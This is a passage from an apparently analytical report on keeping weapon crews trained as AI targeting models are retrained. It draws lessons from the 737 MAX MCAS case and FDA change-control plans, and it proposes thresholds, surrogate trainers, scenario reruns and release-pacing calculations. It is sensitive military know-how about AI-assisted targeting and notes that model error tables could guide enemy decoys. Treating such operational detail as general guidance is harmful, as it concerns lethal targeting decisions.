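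The line between Levels B and C would be the most useful for targeting models. Level B covers facts that pilots can learn from a computer course, and Level C covers responses they need a device to practise. A crew that has spent weeks accepting the label "launcher" on tankers may need practice to stop, even if everyone has read that the new version gets tankers wrong.

The board's method is too slow for a fortnightly release cycle. It also starts from a list of design changes, which a retrained model lacks.

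### How the method failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than the previous 737, and they are mounted further forward and higher. At steep angles they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS that automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

Boeing wanted the board to require no more than Level B, which would spare airlines the cost of simulator sessions. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, it had agreed to charge Southwest Airlines $1 million less per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a strong financial interest in a low rating, and it was also the board's main source of information about the differences.

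In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA's training specialists agreed, on the understanding that it would operate only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Meanwhile, Boeing was extending MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the tail much further. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the extension and misled the FAA about it. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. The FAA board's 2017 report set Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

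Pilots of the previous 737 could therefore move to the MAX after a computer course, which at some airlines took about an hour on a tablet. Neither the course nor the manual explained the new function.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air jet repeatedly until it crashed. Boeing and the FAA responded with written notices reminding pilots of an existing procedure for a tail that moves by itself, and Boeing named MCAS to airlines a few days later. In March 2019, bad sensor data activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines jet. According to the preliminary accident report, the crew cut power to the tail's motor, as the procedure directs, but could not move the tail by hand. That jet also crashed, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

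The second crash suggests that a written notice was not enough, but it does not prove that simulator practice would have been. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and that sensor's failure also set off several alarms. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not reproduced those alarms when it tested how pilots would respond.

Pilots might also have learned the wrong thing from the simulators of the time. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that its MAX simulator software could not reproduce some flight conditions, and said it had corrected the fault. The New York Times reported that the simulators had not accurately reproduced how hard it is to turn the hand wheel that adjusts the tail at high speed, the difficulty the Ethiopian crew faced.

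The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilot. Every MAX pilot had to complete simulator sessions that covered MCAS and moving the tail by hand. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.

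A targeting-model programme could repeat several of these mistakes. If someone decides what training crews need while the developer is still changing the model, the decision may rest on a version that crews never receive. The developer may also prefer to send a written notice because hands-on training would delay the release. An independent tester should therefore compare the final version with the old one, and check that the simulator can reproduce the new errors before crews practise on it.

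### Approving model changes in advance

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that contain learned models, such as software used to find signs of disease in scans. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a significant change. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without seeking approval for each one.

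The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The manufacturer first lists the changes it intends to make. It then describes how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release each update, including the results the model must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the model still finds a stated share of tumours. If the model failed that test, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. A change to the device's basic purpose would need a new review.

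Manufacturers should state in the device's labelling, which includes its instructions, that the device contains a learned model and has an authorised plan, so that users can expect updates to alter its performance. The guidance recommends that manufacturers update the labelling after each change with a summary of what changed and the evidence behind it. The law also lets the FDA require manufacturers to notify users if a device does not work as intended under the plan.

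The Pentagon could use the same approach for a retrained targeting model. An initial approval could allow developers to add images of existing target types, as long as the new version stayed within fixed limits on new errors. This would also help define when an autonomous weapon has changed too much to be covered by its earlier approval under Directive 3000.09.

However, the FDA's plan mainly covers whether a manufacturer may release an update. It has no equivalent of aviation's levels of training, and a doctor can receive revised instructions without practising on the cases that changed. A programme would still need its own rule for when crews must train again.

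### A decision table for targeting models

The table below combines aviation's graded training with limits fixed in advance. All its thresholds are proposals. No armed force is known to use them, and no experiment has tested them on weapon crews.

Each decision depends on comparing the new version with the version the crew last practised on, using three factors. The first is the rate of new errors, which is one minus the compatibility score. The second is concentration, or how much the error rate rises for a target type or viewing condition that crews can recognise. The third is consequence, or what could happen if crews kept their old habits. Testers should take all measurements at the confidence thresholds crews use.

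| Outcome | Number of new errors | Concentration | Consequence of keeping old habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Below 1% | No group's error rate rises by 2 points or more | No change in which labels crews should check |
| Written notice | 1% to 3% | A group's error rate rises by 2 to 5 points | Some delay or wasted checks |
| Short practice on the changed cases | Over 3%, up to 10% | One or two groups rise by more than 5 points | A missed target or a strike on the wrong object |
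| Full requalification | Over 10% | Three or more groups rise by more than 5 points | Wrong decisions across much of the crew's work |

The most serious result in any column decides the outcome. In the earlier comparison on 1,000 contacts, the 40 new errors are 4.4 percent of the contacts the old version identified correctly, which is enough to require short practice. If 25 of those errors are among 30 tankers, their concentration also requires short practice, as does the risk of striking a civilian tanker.

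Suppose another update introduces only five new errors, or 0.6 percent. If they are scattered among hundreds of trucks at long range, and crews already check those labels, nobody needs to do anything. But if the model now labels five of ten ambulances as military trucks, crews need practice, even though the total is small.

The consequence column also reveals changes that the other two miss. Suppose a wrong strike would do so much harm that crews should accept a label without checking only if it is at least 99 percent reliable. If reliability falls from 99.5 to 98 percent, the error rate rises by only 1.5 points, but crews must now check labels they used to accept, and they need practice to break that habit.

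One exception would prevent unnecessary training sessions. If an update causes more errors in a certain kind of label, but crews already have to check every label of that kind and their checks reliably catch the mistakes, a written notice is enough. Crews would respond the same way, though they should expect to find more mistakes.

Improvements to a model can require training too. The crew that has to unlearn its doubts about crane trucks should at least receive a notice, and a short session would be better if launchers that resemble crane trucks are common. Practice should also include cases that have not changed. Otherwise crews might become too cautious about every label, as did the people in the experiment by Bowers and colleagues who had only read about an AI teammate's weaknesses.

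Small test sets make it hard to justify choosing the "no action" row for rare targets. To rule out an error rate above 2 percent, testers need the model to make no mistakes on about 150 separate tankers. If they have only 20, they should send a notice that the new version's performance on tankers is uncertain. They should also confirm any apparent rise above the 5-point line on fresh images before calling crews in.

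The thresholds may also be too strict for some models. Yan and colleagues found 9 percent new errors from chance alone. That level would trigger short practice after every retraining, or 26 sessions a year for a model retrained every two weeks. If a targeting model changed that much, the developer could train it with methods that reduce new errors, or the programme could hold back some releases.

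Aviation's tests with pilots suggest a way to find better thresholds. A programme could divide crews who trained on the old version into three groups. One would receive the new version with no warning, another would read a notice, and the third would practise on the changed cases. All three would then judge the same contacts. If the crews who read the notice did as well as those who practised, a notice would be enough for an update of that kind. Repeating the test with a few updates of different sizes would give the programme some evidence for setting the table's thresholds without testing every release.

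### When small changes add up

A developer could stay below every threshold and still end up with a model that crews no longer know. Suppose each release turns 0.9 percent of the remaining right answers into new errors, scattered so that no group stands out. If testers compare each release only with the one before it, the table gives "no action" every time. After n releases, the share of the original version's right answers that are now wrong is

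1 − 0.991ⁿ

provided that no later release repairs them. The right-hand column below assumes instead that each release also repairs a tenth of the errors that have built up.

| Releases since the crew last practised | New errors, with no repairs | New errors, with a tenth repaired each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 10.3% | 6.2% |

Either way, the fourth release passes the proposed threshold for short practice, after eight weeks of fortnightly releases. Without repairs, the twelfth would require full requalification after 24 weeks, although no single update had led to even a written notice.

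The same thing can happen within one group. If the error rate on tankers starts at 2 percent and rises by 1.5 points with each release, no single rise reaches the 2-point limit. After six releases the rate is 11 percent, and a crew that learned to trust the label on tankers now gets a wrong one about one time in nine.

Testers can compare each release with the version the crew last practised on, however many releases ago that was. The same update might then require no training for a crew that practised last week but a session for one that practised four months ago. The comparison avoids needless training when a later release has reversed an earlier change.

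Only practice should reset the comparison. If a written notice also reset it, a crew could receive a dozen notices of small changes in six months and never practise with the model that combines those changes.

Aviation and medical regulators already consider more than the latest change. The FAA's report on the 737 specifies differences training for pairs of variants, so a pilot's training requirements depend on which 737 the pilot flew before. The FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers compare a modified device with the unmodified one and assess the combined effect of all planned changes.

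The extra testing should take little work for a targeting model. If crews practise every six months and releases come every 14 days, there will be about 13 earlier versions to compare with the new one. Testers can store each version's outputs on a fixed set of images and compare them automatically. They should also keep the old models to run on images of new enemy equipment.

Whether a crew needs to train again depends on what has changed since the model version it practised on, which may differ from the version in the field that day. A crew that finishes a course on a trainer ten releases behind has already missed ten releases of changes and may need a practice session before its first mission.

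## Bringing the trainer and its scenarios up to the new version

Once a programme decides that a crew needs practice, the trainer team has to show that crew how the new version behaves. The team can run the fielded model in the trainer, or use a behavioural surrogate, a simple program that reproduces the model's measured rates of right and wrong answers. It can also replay labels the model has already produced on recorded footage, or let crews practise on the weapon itself in a training mode.

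Nobody appears to have published update times for targeting models in trainers, so the delays in this table are estimates.

| Route | Work for each new version | Likely delay | Clearances and rights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fielded model in the trainer | Install the model and the software around it, then check its answers | Days on an approved platform, otherwise months | A trainer cleared for the model, and a licence to run a copy | Simulated images may change the model's answers |
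| Behavioural surrogate | Measure the new error rates and load them | Minutes to load, but days or weeks to measure | Permission to test the model and share the results | Shows only the errors that testers have measured |
| Replay | Run the new version over stored footage | Hours | Clearance for the footage and labels | Crews cannot move the camera |
| Fielded equipment in a training mode | Update the weapon and check that the mode still works | None for the model | A training mode from the manufacturer | Ties up the weapon, and suitable targets are scarce |

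### Running the fielded model

The trainer needs both the model's weights and the software that runs with them. In the fielded system, this software scales each image before the network processes it. After that, it removes duplicate boxes, follows objects from frame to frame and applies the confidence threshold. If technicians install new weights with an older version of this software, crews may see labels that never appear in the field. The developer should therefore supply the weights and software as one package, along with some recorded images and the fielded system's outputs for them. The trainer team can then run the same images and compare the outputs before any crew uses the new version. Even an exact copy of the fielded system may behave differently on rendered images, because the model was trained on real sensor footage.

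The team also has to keep a record of which version each device is running. *Guidance for Configuration and Control of Loadable Software Parts* (2014), from the avionics standards publisher ARINC, covers this for civil flight simulators.

A developer may be unwilling or unable to hand over its source code. Civil aviation has a guideline for supplying software to simulator makers when intellectual property or export controls make that difficult, according to a listing by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. A similar arrangement should work for a targeting model, because a trainer can run the weights without the training data or the code that produced them. But anyone who holds the weights can search them for weaknesses, so the trainer needs the same protection as the weapon. The contract must also cover later versions, or each retraining could lead to a data-rights dispute like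 the one over the F-35's simulator.

### Rehosting and the ARINC 610 guidance

Engineers rehost a fielded system's software either by making the trainer's computers imitate the original processor or by rebuilding the software for a commercial one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* describes the F-35-in-a-Box as a full rehosting of the jet's operational flight program. Its long delays show that a rehosted trainer can be accurate and still arrive late.

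One difficulty is that instructors use the simulator in ways that are impossible in a real aircraft. They freeze an exercise to explain a mistake, save a snapshot and return to it, or move the aircraft instantly to another place. In *Concurrency*, Caylor (2002) gives the example of practising instrument landings. If the instructor returns the aircraft to the start of the approach each time, a pilot can fly five approaches in 20 minutes instead of 60. Flight software not designed for this may need restarting after each jump.

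ARINC first published its guidance on the problem, Report 610, in the 1980s. The edition that Caylor describes defines 22 simulator functions, including freezes, repositioning and running faster than real time. The current edition, 610C, is ARINC's *Guidance for Design of Aircraft Equipment and Software* (2009). ARINC recommends that designers of new or modified aircraft use it whenever a trainer may need the aircraft's hardware or software.

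These functions can also affect targeting models. A detector such as YOLO processes each image separately, so freezing the picture should not affect it, but it may affect the software that tracks objects between frames. If an instructor freezes the screen while a tanker is mislabelled "launcher", the tracker could count the same picture hundreds of times and raise the confidence score for that label. After a jump to another location, it could attach the old label to whatever vehicle now occupies that part of the screen. Developers can prevent both faults by pausing the tracker during a freeze and clearing its memory after a jump.

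ARINC's committee preferred to build simulator functions into the flight software itself. Caylor reports that some programmes had kept a separate version for simulators, but training was a low priority for money and staff, and the simulator version diverged from the flight version. A trainer edition of a targeting model could easily diverge from the operational model in the same way.

The usual objection is that a simulator's freeze function could activate in flight. The guidance recommends a hardware pin that indicates whether the equipment is in an aircraft or a simulator, plus a continuous signal from the simulator's main computer. If either is missing, the equipment disables its training functions. By 2002, more than a dozen types of civil aircraft were flying with such functions in their flight-management systems.

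Cost has been a bigger obstacle. Companies ignored many recommendations in the 188-page second edition, largely because they expected full compliance to be expensive, and the committee cut the next edition to 28 pages. Caylor worked for CAE, a simulator maker that benefits when aircraft makers do more of this work. But he also reports that engineers who checked the C-130J transport aircraft against the guidance concluded that its flight software needed no changes.

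In Caylor's other military example, nobody had required the avionics supplier to consider training. The U.S. Army's Little Bird helicopters were about two years into an avionics upgrade when the avionics engineers first spoke to the simulator engineers, during negotiations over the simulator contract. By then the equipment was nearly finished, and the simulator team had to work out how it would respond to each function and find ways around any problems.

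### Releasing the same software to aircraft and trainers

Fields and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers release the same software to aircraft and trainers at the same time, which they call "hyper-concurrency". Under their plan, the teams that develop, test and train with the software share a simulated environment from the start, and the aircraft's requirements include the ARINC 610 functions. Developers package the software in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run the same way on different computers. Automated tests then check each new build under the conditions in which the aircraft and the trainer will use it. If the build passes, the same package goes to the aircraft and the trainer.

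The team tried much of this on a 15-month programme for an unmanned aircraft's mission system. At first, an engineer sometimes needed a full day to install software on one test rig. After the team automated the process, it could change, test and install software within minutes, and it typically updated its test laboratory up to five times a day. It used the same environment to update a cockpit demonstrator that resembled a flight trainer.

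Fields and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstration did not involve keeping a real training system up to date. They also expect the approach to be much harder with aircraft already in service, whose designers did not plan for it, and they largely leave aside contracts and data rights. A trial with a classified trainer in daily use by crews would be a much tougher test.

Putting the software through the same tests for both the aircraft and the trainer could also let the trainer team find faults before the crews do. Engineers sometimes discover faults in an aircraft's software only when they install it in a trainer, and by then the aircraft may already have the update.

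Fields and colleagues suggest separating safety-critical software from mission software, so that mission software could change often under a standing approval without certifying the whole aircraft each time. A targeting model would presumably count as mission software. The separation would stop a faulty update from affecting the flight controls, but it would not protect a fuel tanker on the ground from a targeting error. The model would still need its own limits on new errors.

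### What the U.S. Air Force's common standards have achieved

The Air Force is also trying to give its many kinds of trainer a common design through a programme called Simulator Common Architecture Requirements and Standards (SCARS). *Simulator Common Architecture and Requirements (SCARS)*, a briefing by two of the programme's leaders (Delgadillo and Baker, 2026), describes its main parts. Each site has shared computers that host the simulation software, and a central security team scans and patches them remotely. Standards replace the custom connections inside each trainer, and ARINC 610C is mandatory when trainers use aircraft parts. A library holds software that several trainers can share. Engineers could then prepare one package of a retrained targeting model for many trainers.

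In December 2025 AFLCMC, the organisation that buys Air Force simulators, reported that it had "successfully demonstrated" that the shared platform can host a virtualised classified flight program. A virtualised program runs on a software imitation of its original computer, so the trainer does not need the aircraft's own hardware. The result suggests that classified mission software does not need dedicated equipment. However, the report of it is one line on a slide, which omits the aircraft's name and any measure of performance. A targeting model might also need different processors to keep up with live video.

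The demonstration did not approve any trainer for use. A training system must first have its own authority to operate (ATO), an official's formal acceptance of its cybersecurity risks. Delgadillo and Baker sum up the rule as "No ATO, no SCARS". Engineers must then apply the standards for connecting to the shared computers and for common security controls, and the trainer must pass tests of both before the central security team connects it. Software that will run on the shared computers goes through separate certification. Staff must still carry out the Air Force's older checks that a simulator matches its aircraft and the current threat.

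The programme plans a tool to automate the paperwork for the authority to operate, but not before fiscal 2028. Delgadillo and Baker do not discuss whether new weights would count as new software and need certification each time. If so, a model released every fortnight would need certification 26 times a year. An approval that covered later versions within fixed limits, like the FDA's change plans for medical devices, would avoid this.

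The parts of the design closest to a targeting model are also unfinished. In the April 2026 example of a standard trainer, the connection for sensor models is still "TBD". The shared simulation of targeting pods, the camera and laser units that aircraft carry to find and track targets, is due in fiscal 2028. The Air Force's first conversions to the virtual design are two types of F-16 trainer.

Another plan would combine SCARS, the Joint Simulation Environment and several open design standards, including one for autonomous systems, into a toolkit for government and industry. But AFLCMC warned in an April 2026 briefing that "establishing the standards isn't enough". The office in charge of each aircraft decides how soon its trainers adopt them. SCARS gives trainer programmes money for this, so they don't have to find all of it in budgets that have often favoured the aircraft.

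### Working a surrogate through

A surrogate imitates the model's outputs without using its weights. Testers first measure how often the new version gives each output for each target type in each condition. Suppose it labels fuel tankers seen from the side at medium range "tanker" 70 percent of the time and "launcher" 25 percent of the time, and fails to detect them the other 5 percent. When a simulated tanker appears in that position, the trainer draws a random number between 0 and 1. It shows "tanker" if the number is below 0.70, "launcher" if it is from 0.70 to 0.95, and nothing if it is higher. It then picks a confidence score from those the model gave in matching test cases, so the threshold slider also behaves realistically.

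To update the surrogate, a technician only has to load a new table of rates. Most of the work goes into measuring them. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, testers need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

labelled examples. For a 5 percent error rate and a margin of 2 points, that is 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 457. Ten target types, three ranges and four viewing angles make 120 combinations, so a full table takes about 55,000 examples for every version.

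The testers can run each version on the same held-out set, instead of labeling 55,000 new images each time, as long as the set still resembles what crews see in the field. But there may not be even 457 images of rare equipment, and combinations with higher error rates need more, about 1,537 for a 20 percent error rate.

A programme could save effort by measuring only the most important combinations closely. Measuring 20 combinations to within 2 points and the other 100 to within 5 would take about 16,400 examples. But a 5-point margin is wide enough to hide the difference between a label that crews can accept and one they should check, so choosing the 20 would need an instructor as well as an engineer.

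A surrogate with accurate error rates can still teach crews the wrong lesson about when errors occur. If it drew a new label for every video frame, the label on a tanker would flicker between "tanker" and "launcher", and crews would learn to distrust flickering labels. But the real model might show "launcher" steadily for as long as the tanker stayed side-on. The surrogate should therefore draw a label once and keep it until viewing conditions change.

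Groups of similar vehicles are harder to simulate. Suppose five identical tankers drive past in a convoy, and the surrogate mislabels each as a launcher with a probability of 25 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets the wrong label is 76 percent (1 − 0.75⁵), but the chance that all five do is only about one in 1,000. Crews would usually see a mixture of labels and realise that something was wrong. A real model could easily give all five tankers the same label. It would then mislabel the whole convoy a quarter of the time, and the crew would have no mixture of labels to alert them. To reproduce this, testers have to measure how often errors occur together, which takes even more data.

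Crews also cannot learn anything new about the model by practising with a surrogate. If no tester has tried the model on ambulances, the table has no separate rate for them, and the trainer will use the rate for similar vehicles.

A table of error rates is easier to share between organisations than a set of weights, and a trainer that uses the table does not need a licence to run the model. The contract must still let testers measure the model and pass on the results. The table may also be secret, because an enemy that knew which vehicles the model mislabels could use that to choose its decoys.

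FENIX, an F-35 trainer, applies a similar idea to a whole aircraft by emulating the jet without running its flight program. EIN Presswire's *13th Fighter Squadron integrates FENIX simulators into Valiant Shield 26* (2026) describes a June exercise in which 13 pilots used it at Misawa Air Base in Japan. Working with controllers hundreds of miles away, they practised defending Guam against missiles. This suggests that an emulated trainer can be good enough for practising coordination, but it is not evidence that one can teach pilots when to doubt a label.

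### Replaying the model's output

For replay, the team runs the new version over stored recordings of real missions and saves every box, label and confidence score. The team should also save detections below the usual threshold, so that the slider still works. The trainer then plays each recording with the saved boxes on top. The labels match what the fielded version would give on that footage if the rest of the software is the same. The trainer doesn't need a copy of the model.

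Replay works well for short drills on the changed cases. In half an hour, a crew could go through 40 clips and decide whether to accept, reject or check the labels. The clips would include tankers, crane trucks and some vehicles that the update has not affected. An instructor can also show the old and new labels on the same clip to make a change obvious.

When a label looks doubtful, the best response is often to fly round the vehicle and look from another side. Crews cannot do this with a recording, which contains only the views from the original flight, so those who practise only on recordings may get into the habit of deciding from one angle. They may also start to remember individual clips, so the team needs enough clips to rotate them.

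### Practising on the fielded equipment

When the training mode is built into the weapon itself, crews always practise on the version the weapon is running. After each update, the team still has to check that the training mode works and that its exercises run properly.

Crews practise with the targeting model only if it processes the targets they see. A training mode that draws a launcher symbol directly on the screen bypasses the model. To exercise the model, the training mode has to feed images to it, or the crew has to point the real sensor at real vehicles. Few training ranges have a good selection of enemy launchers and decoys, though. Pilots also avoid using some F-35 functions on open ranges because an adversary might observe them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

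According to Luckenbaugh, Rorer told the December 2025 conference that the F-35's built-in training functions also do not exchange data with the other aircraft in a carrier's air wing, such as the F/A-18 and E-2. The Navy has been pressing the F-35 programme office to fix this.

New F-35s also carry a unit that sends the aircraft's time and position to instructors during live exercises. Airforce Technology's *Cubic secures follow-on contract for F-35 P5 Internal Subsystems* reports an order for 140 units for one production lot. A similar record of the model's labels, together with what each object really was, would let instructors show crews afterwards which labels the crew should have questioned.

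Practicing on the weapon also takes it away from operations and creates a danger that simulators do not. Someone could mistake a simulated target for a real one or leave the training mode on. ARINC's hardware pin would not help, because it only indicates whether the equipment is in an aircraft or a simulator.

A programme can combine these routes, for example by sending crews replay clips within a day or two of an update while engineers prepare the full model for a simulator in which crews can manoeuvre. Clips would also suit deployed units. NAVAIR's *Joint Simulation Environment* (2024), a briefing by the U.S. Navy's aviation command, describes plans for less detailed simulators to help deployed crews maintain the skills they learned at the main sites.

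### Tagging and rerunning the scenarios

Once the new version is in the trainer, the team has to check which exercises still teach what they were meant to. It can do this quickly only if each scenario has a tag recording the model behaviour it depends on. The tag for the crane-truck exercise might read: "Crane truck, boom folded, seen from above. Model labels it 'launcher' at 70 percent confidence or more. Crew should take a second look and reject the label." The tag should also record the threshold and the last model version on which the scenario worked.

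A test program can then run each scenario without a crew, along the routes that crews usually fly, and compare the model's labels with the tag. Some errors appear only in certain light or from certain angles, so the program should vary both and run each scenario several times. If an error appears in one run out of five, ten runs have about an 11 percent chance of missing it, and 20 runs about a 1 percent chance.

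These reruns need the real model. A surrogate reproduces only the errors in its table, so rerunning the library on one would not reveal any mistake that testers had not already measured.

Suppose a library contains 120 scenarios. After the model is updated, 84 still work, 22 depend on an error the model no longer makes, and 14 contain a new, unplanned error.

The team can keep the 84 scenarios that passed in use and add the new version to their tags. Some, such as exercises in radio procedure, will have passed because they barely depend on the model. An instructor should fly a few of the others as a spot check, because the test program follows only the routes it has been given.

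The 22 scenarios need new purposes. For crews who trained on the old version, the crane-truck exercise can become practice in accepting labels they used to reject. It should be paired with a scenario that shows one of the new errors, because seeing only the old error fixed may persuade crews that the model has improved in every respect. New crews have no habit to unlearn, so their version could replace the crane truck with a fuel tanker. The team should also archive the original exercise, since a later retraining may bring the error back and some units may still be using the older model.

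Instructors should stop using the 14 scenarios with unplanned errors until someone has examined them, first by checking whether the fielded version makes the same mistake on real footage. If it doesn't, the error comes from the trainer, and crews who practised with it would learn to distrust a reliable label. In that case, the team should correct or replace the simulated vehicle.

If the mistake is real, the team should report it to the developer. The instructor can then decide whether the error belongs in the exercise. In a lesson on handing over between shifts, a mislabelled tanker may only be a distraction, so the author can replace it with another vehicle. In a lesson on judging labels, the same error may be what crews need to see, in which case the author should rewrite the teaching point and update the tag.

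In this example, 36 scenarios, or 30 percent of the library, need attention. If each took an instructor two days, the work would come to 72 instructor-days. With a release every ten working days, a programme would need eight instructors doing almost nothing else. Most updates would presumably affect fewer scenarios, but a programme with frequent releases should still repair scenarios about dangerous mistakes first and leave the rest out of use for a while.

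Rerunning the library cannot reveal a problem with a vehicle that appears in none of its scenarios. If the library has no fuel tanker, all 120 scenarios could pass while crews learned nothing about the tanker error. The team therefore also has to check that at least one scenario covers each important group of new errors found by comparing the two versions.

### Making scenarios from field data

The footage used to retrain the model can help fill these gaps. A tool like Project Maven's "train AI" button saves frames from a situation that the model handled poorly in the field. The position, time of day, camera angle and weather can usually be recovered as well.

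A scenario author can use the clip for replay straight away. To make a scenario in which crews can manoeuvre, the author rebuilds the scene with a similar vehicle, terrain and lighting, then runs the new version of the model on it to see whether the model behaves as it did on the real footage. If it does, an instructor writes the teaching point and the tag. Moving the scene to different terrain may also help conceal where the original aircraft was flying.

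The new version has trained on the corrected examples, so it will probably label most of them correctly. These examples can show crews what has improved, but they are unlikely to reveal new errors. To find those, the author needs footage that the developer kept out of training, especially the clips on which the old and new versions disagree.

New scenario material could become available quickly, as an example from the F-35 shows. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced a test flight in which a learned model helped to identify emitters (sources of signals, such as radars). After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. This is the company's account of a single demonstration, and it doesn't mention simulators. But the engineers had labelled recordings of the emitters by the time the new model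 was ready, and a scenario author could have started with the same files.

### Six-monthly baselines for the Joint Simulation Environment

New enemy equipment must also be added to the simulation before crews can practise against it. The Joint Simulation Environment receives these additions in baselines, which are numbered sets of simulated aircraft, weapons and air defences. In 2024 NAVAIR planned to issue one every year. By December 2025 AFLCMC's roadmap showed one every six months, with the "best available" intelligence models. Both roadmaps are labelled conceptual, so the six-month schedule is only a plan.

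Before a new model enters a baseline, engineers at the Navy's Maryland site must integrate it, verify its performance and run regression tests to check that it hasn't broken anything that worked before. These steps protect crews from a faulty simulation, but they also limit how fast a newly discovered launcher can reach the simulator.

If a new launcher turned up just after a baseline, developers might teach the targeting model to recognise it within days, while crews waited almost six months to see it in the simulator. Replay would let crews start training on it sooner, since it needs only footage of the real launcher.

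A new baseline can also break scenarios even if the targeting model hasn't changed. If engineers improve the simulated tanker's shape or the way sunlight falls on it, the model may label it differently. The team should therefore rerun the whole scenario library after each new baseline and each retraining. It should avoid installing both changes at once, because it would then need extra tests to tell which one caused a new error.

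## Pacing model releases and checking that crews are current

A trainer team that needs three weeks to update its scenarios cannot keep up with a model that changes every two weeks. The programme must then either slow the releases or let crews work with a version they have not practised on. Slower releases give the enemy more time to study the version in use, but crews working with an unfamiliar version will miss some of its new errors.

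### Ways to pace releases

A programme can freeze the model before a deployment, so that crews go into the field with the version they trained on. The trainer team then has only one version to match. But an enemy who finds a decoy that fools the frozen version can keep using it until the deployment ends, so someone needs the authority to update the model during the deployment if a fix is urgent.

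Grouping updates into scheduled releases is less rigid. Suppose the developer finishes a version every two weeks but sends crews only the newest one every 12 weeks. Crews train once instead of six times, and they never encounter errors that are introduced and fixed between releases. However, improvements reach crews an average of five weeks after they are finished, and a fix for a new decoy could take ten.

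A programme can also release an update to a few units first and watch how they cope. Meanwhile, the other units stay exposed to whatever the update fixes, and the force has two versions in use at once. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* describes a doctor who works at two hospitals, enters the same symptoms into two separately updated copies of a diagnostic system, and gets two different diagnoses. An operator who moves between units could likewise see the same fuel tanker classified in two different ways. The training simulator would also need both versions.

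Keeping the previous version selectable lets crews return to it if the new one performs badly. In the grid experiment by Solomon and colleagues, some participants could reject each update after watching the old and new agents on the layout where the two agents' scores differed most. These participants' final agents scored 9.77 on average, compared with 8.11 for participants whose agents updated automatically. A weapon crew would rarely have time for such a comparison during a mission. Returning to the old version also brings back its weakness to new decoys.

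If the equipment has enough computing power, it could run both versions and flag every contact where they disagree. In the earlier comparison on 1,000 contacts, crews would have 110 to 140 flags to look at, including all 40 new errors. A flag would not show which version was right, though, and a decoy that fooled both in the same way would not be flagged.

Releasing a model at once with a notice is the fastest way to respond to the enemy, but it leaves crews least prepared. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* considers "update cards", short documents that list what has changed in a model's performance and limits. It warns that developers could hardly maintain these cards for a system that changes every other day, and that the cards might overload users. Frequent changes can also wear down trust outside software. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, guidance on protective equipment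 kept changing without clear reasons, and many doctors became confused and distrustful.

### When releasing at once beats waiting

In the 1,000-contact comparison, the old version makes 100 errors and the new one makes 70, of which 40 are new. The catch rates used here, 70 percent for errors crews have trained on and 20 percent for errors they have not, are assumptions, because nobody appears to have published measurements for weapon crews.

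| | Familiar errors missed | New errors missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, trained crews | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| New version, before training | 9 | 32 | 41 |
| New version, after training | 9 | 12 | 21 |

The better model therefore lets 11 more errors through until crews have trained on it. Releasing it at once beats waiting only if untrained crews catch more than 47.5 percent of the new errors. The general condition is

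b > 1 − (1 − a) × F / N

where a is the share of familiar errors that crews catch, b is the share of new errors they catch, F is the number of old errors the update fixes and N is the number of new ones. Here that is 1 − 0.3 × 70/40 = 0.475.

The result depends heavily on a, the share of familiar errors that crews catch, because well-trained crews have more to lose from an unfamiliar version. If crews catch 90 percent of familiar errors, they must catch 82.5 percent of the new ones for immediate release to be worthwhile. If they catch only 50 percent of familiar errors, catching 12.5 percent of the new ones is enough.

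How long crews stay untrained also matters. Suppose an update is ready on the first day of a 90-day deployment in which crews judge 100 contacts a day.

| Policy | Errors missed in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Keep the old version throughout | 270 |
| Release at once, crews trained after 14 days | 217 |
| Release at once, crews trained after 60 days | 309 |
| Train crews for 14 days, then release | 202 |

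A two-week hold produces the fewest errors, but only about 15 fewer than releasing at once and training quickly. Freezing the model for the whole deployment produces far more errors than the short hold. In this case, immediate release is worse than a freeze only if training takes more than about 40 days.

These figures hold only if the old version keeps performing as it did in testing, which an adapting enemy may prevent. Suppose a new decoy fools the old version but not the new one, and crews catch 20 percent of the errors it causes. Once the decoy adds 14 errors per 1,000 contacts, more than 41 errors per 1,000 get through with the old version, and the programme should release the update at once, even though crews have not trained on it.

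The calculation also leaves out correct labels that crews wrongly doubt. If crews had learned to question 70 percent of the errors the update fixes, they would at first question 49 labels that are now correct. Some errors also do more harm than others, so a programme should weight a strike on a civilian tanker more heavily than an unnecessary check.

### Retraining that penalises new errors

A developer can make the choice easier with updates that introduce fewer new errors. Suppose a different update also makes 70 errors, but only 20 of them are new. Untrained crews would then miss 31 rather than 41, almost the same number as with the old version, so the programme could release the update at once.

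Ordinary training reduces a number called the loss, which rises as the model gives a lower probability to the right answer. The loss takes no account of what the old version did. Bansal and colleagues add a term that does:

new loss = L + λ × D

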